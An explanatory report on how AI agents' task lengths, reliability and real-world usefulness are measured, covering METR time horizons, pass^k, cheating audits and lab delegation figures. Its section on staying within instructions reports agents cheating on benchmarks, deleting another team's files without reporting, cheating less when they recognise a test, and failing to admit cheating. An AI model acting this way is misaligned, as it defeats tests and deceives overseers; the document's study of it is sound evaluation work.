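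Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs to find out what had improved. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two samples aren't strictly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the drop in repeated actions fits the evidence that newer models recover better from their mistakes.

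In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the others.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
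| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published the Opus 4.6 estimate in February, after the new suite had come out.

The new tasks changed the results even for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but that made much less difference.

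These changes weaken one argument for trusting the trend. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the doubling time than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks should raise or lower all models' horizons together. In January, the old models' horizons fell and most of the new models' horizons rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure is within the old confidence interval. METR thinks the tasks it added probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

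Opus 4.6's results showed that the new suite already had too few difficult tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite contained 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need plenty of longer tasks, and METR had almost none. The confidence interval extended to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the original suite. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

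On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It added no more points until November. METR had not published horizons for several other models from this period, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It has limited testing capacity and says that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models.

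### The working week

On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which assesses abilities that could speed up AI research and, according to the rest of its title, "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that were more open-ended, and others that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on code.

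*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR's earlier figures make a horizon of one 40-hour working week plausible, but they can't confirm it. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow nearly fourfold in seven months, which gives about 46 hours in September, when Andon Labs was already testing GPT-6 Astra. But the same calculation applied to Opus 4.6's confidence interval gives a range from 20 hours to about 250. Any precision in the new figure has to come from the new tasks, and the human times for the longest of those are also estimates.

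METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. If the working week is one too, an agent would have about an even chance of completing a METR task as long as the billing migration. If the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon would be between seven and ten hours, or about one working day.

The reported doubling time is easier to interpret next to the earlier ones.

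| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Original suite | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original suite | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, as reported | recent models | about 110 days | 10 times |

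Both suites show faster growth in recent years than over the whole period, which probably explains why Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, when the March 2025 paper said seven. The choice of tasks and starting date also makes a large difference. Comparing November's figure with the 131 days in the table would suggest that progress had sped up, while comparing it with the 89 days would suggest that it had slowed. Neither conclusion is safe, because the tasks changed as well. The estimates support growth by a factor of between five and 17 a year since 2023 or 2024.

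### Errors in the human clock

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human completion times used to calculate it. METR usually has about four human attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR's standard analysis still treats each task's length as if it were known exactly.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in November with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals for the models' horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error would be more serious, for example if METR hired unusually quick or unusually slow people throughout. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17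 or 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We should expect this, because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too short by that factor, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's doesn't change. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. The error therefore matters a great deal for judging whether today's agent can do a particular job, but much less for estimating roughly when agents will be able to do it.

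ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they would with typical engineers, so METR has underestimated the horizons of recent models relative to those of older ones, and the true doubling time is shorter than its estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Failed attempts are another source of error. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR used only the successful attempts to estimate how long each task takes. Suppose four engineers attempt a task. Two finish, in three and five hours, and two give up after eight. METR would record the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is 3.9 hours. If the other two engineers would have needed at least eight hours each, the geometric mean for all four is at least 5.6 hours.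 In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

So METR may be underestimating how long its tasks take the people it hires. But those people take much longer than an employee who already knows the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new recruit or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

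If that ratio held for longer tasks, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to two to eight hours of work by someone who knew the code. This is a much larger correction than any in the reanalysis, though it rests on a handful of tasks. It matters for the billing migration because the engineer the agent would replace has probably worked with the old system for years and may remember the discounts.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

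METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where going from three minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis in October 2026 shows that the first step is much easier. They found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon across most of that range. In their results, a model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a four-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task.

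Their method also changed the horizon estimates. For some models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. These older models, such as GPT-4, no longer matter to companies choosing an agent, but they make up a good part of the trend that people extend into the future.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. They scored each model's ability based on which tasks it could do, using an arbitrary scale rather than minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores almost exactly matched the horizons from a simple version of METR's method, and matched them better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how steadily models have improved, but a less accurate record of how many minutes of work they could do at each point.

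The same question applies to the longer tasks in METR's new suite. Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty might level off or climb steeply beyond the old range's limit of about 30 hours, and that a method that assumes a straight-line trend would not detect the change.

Cotra gives a reason to expect it to flatten, similar to Ngo's point that people can divide the longest projects into parts. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is hard to divide because the parts keep affecting each other, but people regularly divide month-long projects. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces.

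Cotra thinks it probably isn't entirely true, because even well-organised projects benefit from having people who understand the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand all of it might take two months. In that case, difficulty would keep rising with a project's length, but more slowly than the hours a human would need.

METR's rule against tasks that people can easily split becomes harder to follow as tasks get longer. A mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be doing a real year-long task, but few software projects are like that. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead, so a project that takes one person a month but a team a week would count as a week-long task. A horizon measured that way would grow more slowly than METR's once agents reached tasks that teams can share, even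 if the agents improved at the same rate.

### Other kinds of work

Almost all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If two fields differ by a factor of 1,000, a model with a horizon of a 40-hour working week in one could have a horizon of only 2.4 minutes in the other.

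Even within programming, the measured growth rate depends on the test. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that part of the difference comes from the estimates of how long the SWE-bench problems take humans. These assume somebody who knows the project well, and they may be especially low for the easier problems. That would make older models look worse than they were and the growth since then look faster.

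A horizon may mean little in some fields, because it is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is largely true of METR's software tasks, at least outside the range from two to 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and AI success on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues later found the same on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

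When the link between task length and success is weak, *b* in METR's formula is close to zero and the horizon becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in the success rate. With *b* at 0.1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about a seventh of a second. A second agent that succeeded on 55% of 40-hour tasks instead of 50% would have a 50% horizon more than seven times as long. That difference wouldn't be good evidence that only the second agent can take on week-long projects. For work of this kind, the success rate on tasks that resemble the job is more informative.

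## How can an agent's reliability be measured and compared with a person's?

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. An agent that completes 80% of trial migrations might fail on the same fifth of them every time, or it might have a 20% chance of failing on each one. A company needs to know which before it hands over the work, because it can give the migrations that always fail to an engineer, but somebody has to check every migration if the failures are random. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running the same task repeatedly, but they have very little comparable data on people.

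### Once or every time

Programmers who generate code with a model often run it several times and keep any version that passes their tests. The usual measure for this is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A help desk can't work that way, because each customer sees only one attempt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore introduced pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

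pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%.

Testers run each task *n* times and look at every possible group of *k* runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs. Of the 70 possible groups of four runs, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

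In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a chair. The agent being tested has to question the customer, follow the company's rules and update its database. A program compares the database with the one correct result. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at the same task, was about 25%.

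That fall is alarming for a help desk, but it is much smaller than the formula predicts. With a 61% chance of success on every task, GPT-4o would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. The tasks must have differed a lot in difficulty, with the agent succeeding almost every time on some of them.

GPT-5 fits the same pattern. Of METR's tasks near its time horizon, it always completed about a third and never completed another third. We can assume it has a 50% chance of completing each of the remaining tasks and compare it with an agent that has a 50% chance on every task.

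| | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| A third always, a third never, a third mixed | 50% | 66% | 34% |

For an agent like GPT-5, trying again helps much less than the formula suggests, because pass@*k* never rises above two-thirds, however many attempts the agent makes. Repeated success is also much more common than the formula suggests. After five successes in a row on one task, there is a 97% chance that the agent always completes that task. But this helps only a company that needs the same task done again. A hundred clients' databases are a hundred different tasks, so five successful rehearsals on one are weak evidence about the other 99.

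### Longer tasks

τ-bench's tasks are short. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied how reliability changes with length, using 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The shortest take a person up to five minutes and the longest at least two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. The study proposes four measures:

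- The *Reliability Decay Curve* plots pass^*k* against the length of the task.
- The *Variance Amplification Factor* divides the variance in success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones.
- The *Graceful Degradation Score* gives partial credit, with a weight for each part of a task.
- The *Meltdown Onset Point* is the step at which an agent's use of its tools becomes disorderly.

With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Partial-credit scores show that this drop depends on the field.

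| Field | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Agents' performance on document processing hardly declines as tasks get longer, probably because the time a person needs overstates how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

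Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. But their own averages suggest that it falls more slowly if we measure length by the time a person needs. A two-hour task is as long as 24 five-minute tasks. An agent with a 76% chance of completing each five-minute task would complete all 24 about once in 700 attempts, whereas the models completed half of the longest tasks.

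The study's most useful result for a buyer is that scores on short tasks can be a poor guide to scores on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 76% and 75% on the shortest tasks, but 34% and 55% on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on the shortest tasks, with 95%, to fourth on the longest, with 67%. The top four models were within two points of each other on the shortest tasks, so its first place there means little, but it then lost 28 points while the other three lost between 11 and 14. Khanal and colleagues describe this as a difference between ranking by capability and ranking by reliability. But their reliability ranking uses single attempts at the longest tasks, so it doesn't show which models are consistent.

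Two of the new measures, including the variance factor, are also hard to interpret. The four best models had the highest variance factors, between 2.4 and 2.6, and the study advises choosing models with both a high factor and a high success rate. But the variance of a set of successes and failures is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so it is small when *p* is close to 100%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of attempts at shorter tasks and 83.2% at longer ones, and those two rates alone would produce a factor of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6. A model that succeeded on 93.9% of attempts at both lengths would have a factor of 1 and would be the better choice.

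The models with the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, also had the most meltdowns, in 19% and 13% of runs. Khanal and colleagues think stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. Another possible explanation is that their definition counts some ordinary work as a meltdown. At the threshold they chose, an agent has a meltdown if it uses at least four different tools in about five calls, provided its earlier calls were less varied. A programmer could meet that definition by listing a folder, reading a file, editing it, running the tests and reading the file again. The definition also excludes some real failures, such as repeating one useless command for an hour.

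Partial credit is more helpful, but only if the weights reflect how much harm each failure does. An agent that converted every billing record correctly but lost 600 customers' discounts might score 0.9, even though the company would have to reverse the migration.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold as well as on the model. When the researchers added a notepad that the agent could write to and reread on every turn, no model's partial-credit score on the longer tasks improved, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

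### Consistency apart from skill

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. They have tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

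Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and injected faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools but often had trouble when the same request was reworded. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

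The scores deliberately leave out how often an agent succeeds, so these results don't necessarily contradict the rapid growth in time horizons. An agent whose success rate rose from 20% to 80% on every task would score 0.36 for consistent outcomes both before and after, even though its pass^5 would rise from 0.03% to 33%. Two other parts of the consistency score reward an agent for taking similar actions and using similar amounts of money and time on each run. An auditor would care about that, but it doesn't affect whether the invoices are right. The study is good evidence that newer models are still sensitive to wording and vary from run to run, but it doesn't show that they are no more dependable than older ones at finishing a job.

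Predictability matters more for replacing a human checker. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where its stated confidence is 80%. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that always reports 80% and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to inspect. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models discriminate less well than older ones.

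For harmful failures, the researchers use

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity),

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that does serious damage in 1% of them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because an average would hide rare disasters. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

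### Staying within instructions

An agent can also get the right result in a way its instructions forbid. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could break the shop's rules in a τ-bench task by processing a return without the customer's confirmation, and still pass because the database ends up correct. An employer would fault a person for that, so a fair test of reliability has to count it as a failure.

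Checking runs for cheating can change the results a great deal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models weren't warned against cheating, their average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% once the audit removed passes that involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Telling models not to cheat and threatening automatic failure reduced cheating from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

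The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

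| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 made more money than Claude Opus 5.5 in the vending simulation, so a ranking by results can differ greatly from a ranking by conduct. The exact figures are uncertain, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

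Even at the lowest rates, cheating becomes likely over many jobs. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of jobs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 jobs, and at 4.1% the chance is 98%. The rates could be lower on a company's own jobs if those offer fewer temptations than scenarios written to detect cheating.

Agents may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If the effect is general, though, an agent that rarely cheats in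 tests it can recognise could cheat much more often in real use.

Companies can't rely on an agent to admit that it cheated. In experiments by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. An engineer might also hide a shortcut, but none of these tests included people, so nobody knows which of these rates are worse than a person's.

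### Three hundred tasks without a failure

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%, because its tests are too small. If an agent's true success rate is *q*, its chance of completing *n* different tasks without a failure is *q*ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least *q*, testers need enough successes in a row to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln *q*.

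The last column below is the time one person would need to do the same tasks, if each took 40 hours and the person worked 2,000 hours a year.

| Success rate to show | Tasks without a failure | Human time for 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 7 months |
| 97.8% | 135 | 2.7 years |
| 99% | 299 | 6 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 60 years |

The second row shows the rate at which the company in the $400 example could stop checking. If an agent fails once, showing a 99% success rate takes 473 tasks instead of 299. An agent also needs a true success rate well above 99% to have a good chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure. At 99.9%, it would still fail at least once about a quarter of the time.

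Running a few tasks many times can't replace testing many different tasks, because repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail. METR has about 230 tasks, from about 80 families of similar ones, and typically runs each task eight times. Forty tasks run eight times each would produce 320 results, but these may provide little more evidence than 40 results from different tasks. Forty successes in a row support a success rate of only about 93%.

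METR estimates that measuring an agent's 99% time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 99% reliability, would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. If the tasks were too similar, the test could miss a kind of task that the agent fails in ordinary use. The share of tasks with errors would also have to be far below 1%, because a flawless agent would appear to fail whenever the answer key was wrong. τ-bench's airline tasks would need extensive correction to meet that standard, since 48% of them contained errors.

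The tasks would also have to be very short, because agents succeed 99% of the time only on very short tasks, and METR points out that these are harder to design and time. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as horizons at other success rates. Even if that is right, we couldn't work out from the growth rate whether the 99% horizon is currently two minutes or half an hour.

### The same job for both

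People have the same problem. A manager who calls an engineer 99% reliable has almost certainly not watched that engineer complete 299 migrations.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using METR's human attempts to compare agents with the human success rate at each task length. Like agents, people succeed less often as tasks get longer, so a fixed target success rate becomes more demanding relative to human performance. Suppose skilled people complete 95% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 40-hour tasks. An agent that completes 80% at both lengths is less reliable than a person on the short tasks and much more reliable on the long ones.

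This is the right comparison for the threshold claim, but METR's data are a poor basis for it. METR itself has played down its human success rates because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. METR also asked them to work as fast as possible, and they had less background knowledge than an employee would. These conditions make people look less reliable than they are at work, so an agent could appear superhuman too early. However, the participants were skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities, and may have been better than the average employee, which would have the opposite effect.

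A fair test would first give the agent and the engineer the same migrations and the same information. If the engineer already knows about the sales staff's spreadsheet of discounts, the agent needs access to the spreadsheet or to someone who can mention it. Otherwise the test measures who had better information. Testers could also compare the agent with engineers new to the company, but the result would apply only to newcomers.

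The incentives should resemble those of the job. Engineers who earn a bonus for speed will skip checks that they would make if they could be fired for a double charge. Paying them mainly for correct invoices, and telling the agent that correctness matters more than speed, would better match what the company wants.

The agent and the engineers also need a chance to check their work, because engineers rarely switch a billing system without a trial run and a colleague's review. Ten rehearsals by an agent could cost much less than one attempt by an engineer, so a limit on total cost may be fairer than a limit on hours. Reviewers should score the results without knowing who produced them. They should also record separately when an agent or engineer stops to ask for help, because an early warning does much less harm than a later false report of success.

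The biggest obstacle is the number of tasks required. If engineers succeed on 98% of migrations and the agent on 99%, the agent fails half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, testers would need each side to attempt about 2,300 migrations, which is about 46 years of work for the engineers alone.

### Miles and office hours

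Driving is one kind of work with enough experience to make the comparison. Waymo, Google's sister company, has published analyses that found fewer injury crashes per mile for its driverless cars than for human drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and driverless cars have half as many. Over 100 million miles, the human drivers would have about 100 crashes and the driverless cars about 50, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

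Waymo did these analyses itself, and the results depend on how well it matched the human drivers to its own roads and conditions. But the comparison uses a common unit, the mile, and measures an outcome that is hard to overlook.

A system can perform well on average and still fail in unusual conditions. For example, cars that run the same software might all mishandle the same unusual roadworks, just as copies of one agent might all overlook the same discounts.

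Office work has no standard unit for measuring error rates, as driving has the mile. An hour spent converting records and an hour spent writing a sales letter carry very different risks of harm. Many errors, such as a discount missing from both databases, go unnoticed for months or forever. Companies seldom count employees' mistakes consistently, and they have good reasons not to publish the counts.

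Records like Waymo's would be easiest to build for work that firms do in large volumes and can check. A retailer that handles 3,000 refunds a day could assign them at random to staff and an agent and audit every one. Within two days it would have 3,000 results for each. A firm that moves 100 clients' billing systems a year would need three years of flawless migrations to show 99% reliability, and the agent's developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

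## Do test results carry over to real work?

Researchers at AI companies hand work to agents all day, and OpenAI now reports how often the agents finish it. Few other employers have begun to publish such counts. The success rates are far lower than the same models' test scores would suggest, partly because real work is messier than a test and partly because of how the companies and their critics do the counting.

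### Tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI published the first counts in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines records of researchers' sessions with coding agents for evidence that each task succeeded or failed. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

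Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention, in which a person corrected or redirected the agent. An intervention may take only a minute. In the billing migration, for example, an engineer could tell the agent where to find the spreadsheet of discounts. But the engineer has to be following the work closely enough to notice that the agent needs it.

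OpenAI's next report, in November, therefore gave a more useful figure, the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At the costs in the earlier $400 example, an agent has to succeed 30% of the time to be worth using if a person checks every result and redoes the failures. In March, the agents would have lost the company money in both groups. In October, they would have saved it $64 per task in the first group and $20 in the second, but their success rates were still far below the 97.8% at which the company could stop checking.

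OpenAI's researchers behave as if the agents are worth using. The median researcher used just over $600 worth of agent time a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. People can evidently value an agent highly even if it fails at most of the half-day tasks they give it.

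OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because agents did those tasks unsupervised.

### A different mix of tasks

The success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, but the agents may not have improved that much. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and they may have become better at choosing tasks that suit an agent.

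The choice of tasks matters because success rates vary so much between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks made up 10% of the total, the agents would succeed 30% of the time. If checks made up 40%, the same agents would succeed 47% of the time.

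There are signs of such a shift. OpenAI found that agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Monitoring is probably very similar to the checks that agents do well.

OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this change. If researchers used to give agents the easiest four-hour tasks and now give them difficult ones, the published rates understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate improvement from the change in tasks by applying October's success rate for each kind of task to the March mix, or by giving new agents a sample of the old tasks.

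The classifier can distort the trend too. Suppose it labels 100 tasks as 30 clear successes, 50 clear failures and 20 uncertain outcomes. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 37.5%. If newer agents write more convincing reports, so that 20 of the failures now look uncertain, the rate rises to 50% even though the agents finish no more work. If the classifier overrated success by the same amount every month, each month's figure would still be too high, but the trend would be much less distorted.

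Some evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The agents have clearly taken over some real work, though answering a colleague's question is usually a short task.

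### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power.

The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Claude counts as leading a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the estimate. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from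 July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic weighted the tasks by the human working time they represent.

More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5. If Claude moved a company's billing records and an engineer approved the final switch, Claude would have led the migration, but the company would still be paying the engineer to supervise.

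The 26% is a share of work and OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, so the two numbers can't show which company is ahead. Claude could lead a quarter of the work whether it needs correcting often or rarely. The jump from under 1% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude's contribution grew. If its contribution to a large group of tasks went from just under "most of the work" to just over it, the whole group would move up a level at once. Claude's ratings of its own work may also be biased, since a model that misjudges its contribution might do so in the same direction every time.

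Google is more cautious about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but reports that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Google also published workplace figures in the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on 13 October. Naam's comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) implies that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

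### Freelance projects

AI research is an unusual occupation, and the people delegating the tasks build agents for a living. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) instead tests agents on projects that ordinary clients paid freelancers to complete. An agent attempts each project in full, and evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3% for it, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

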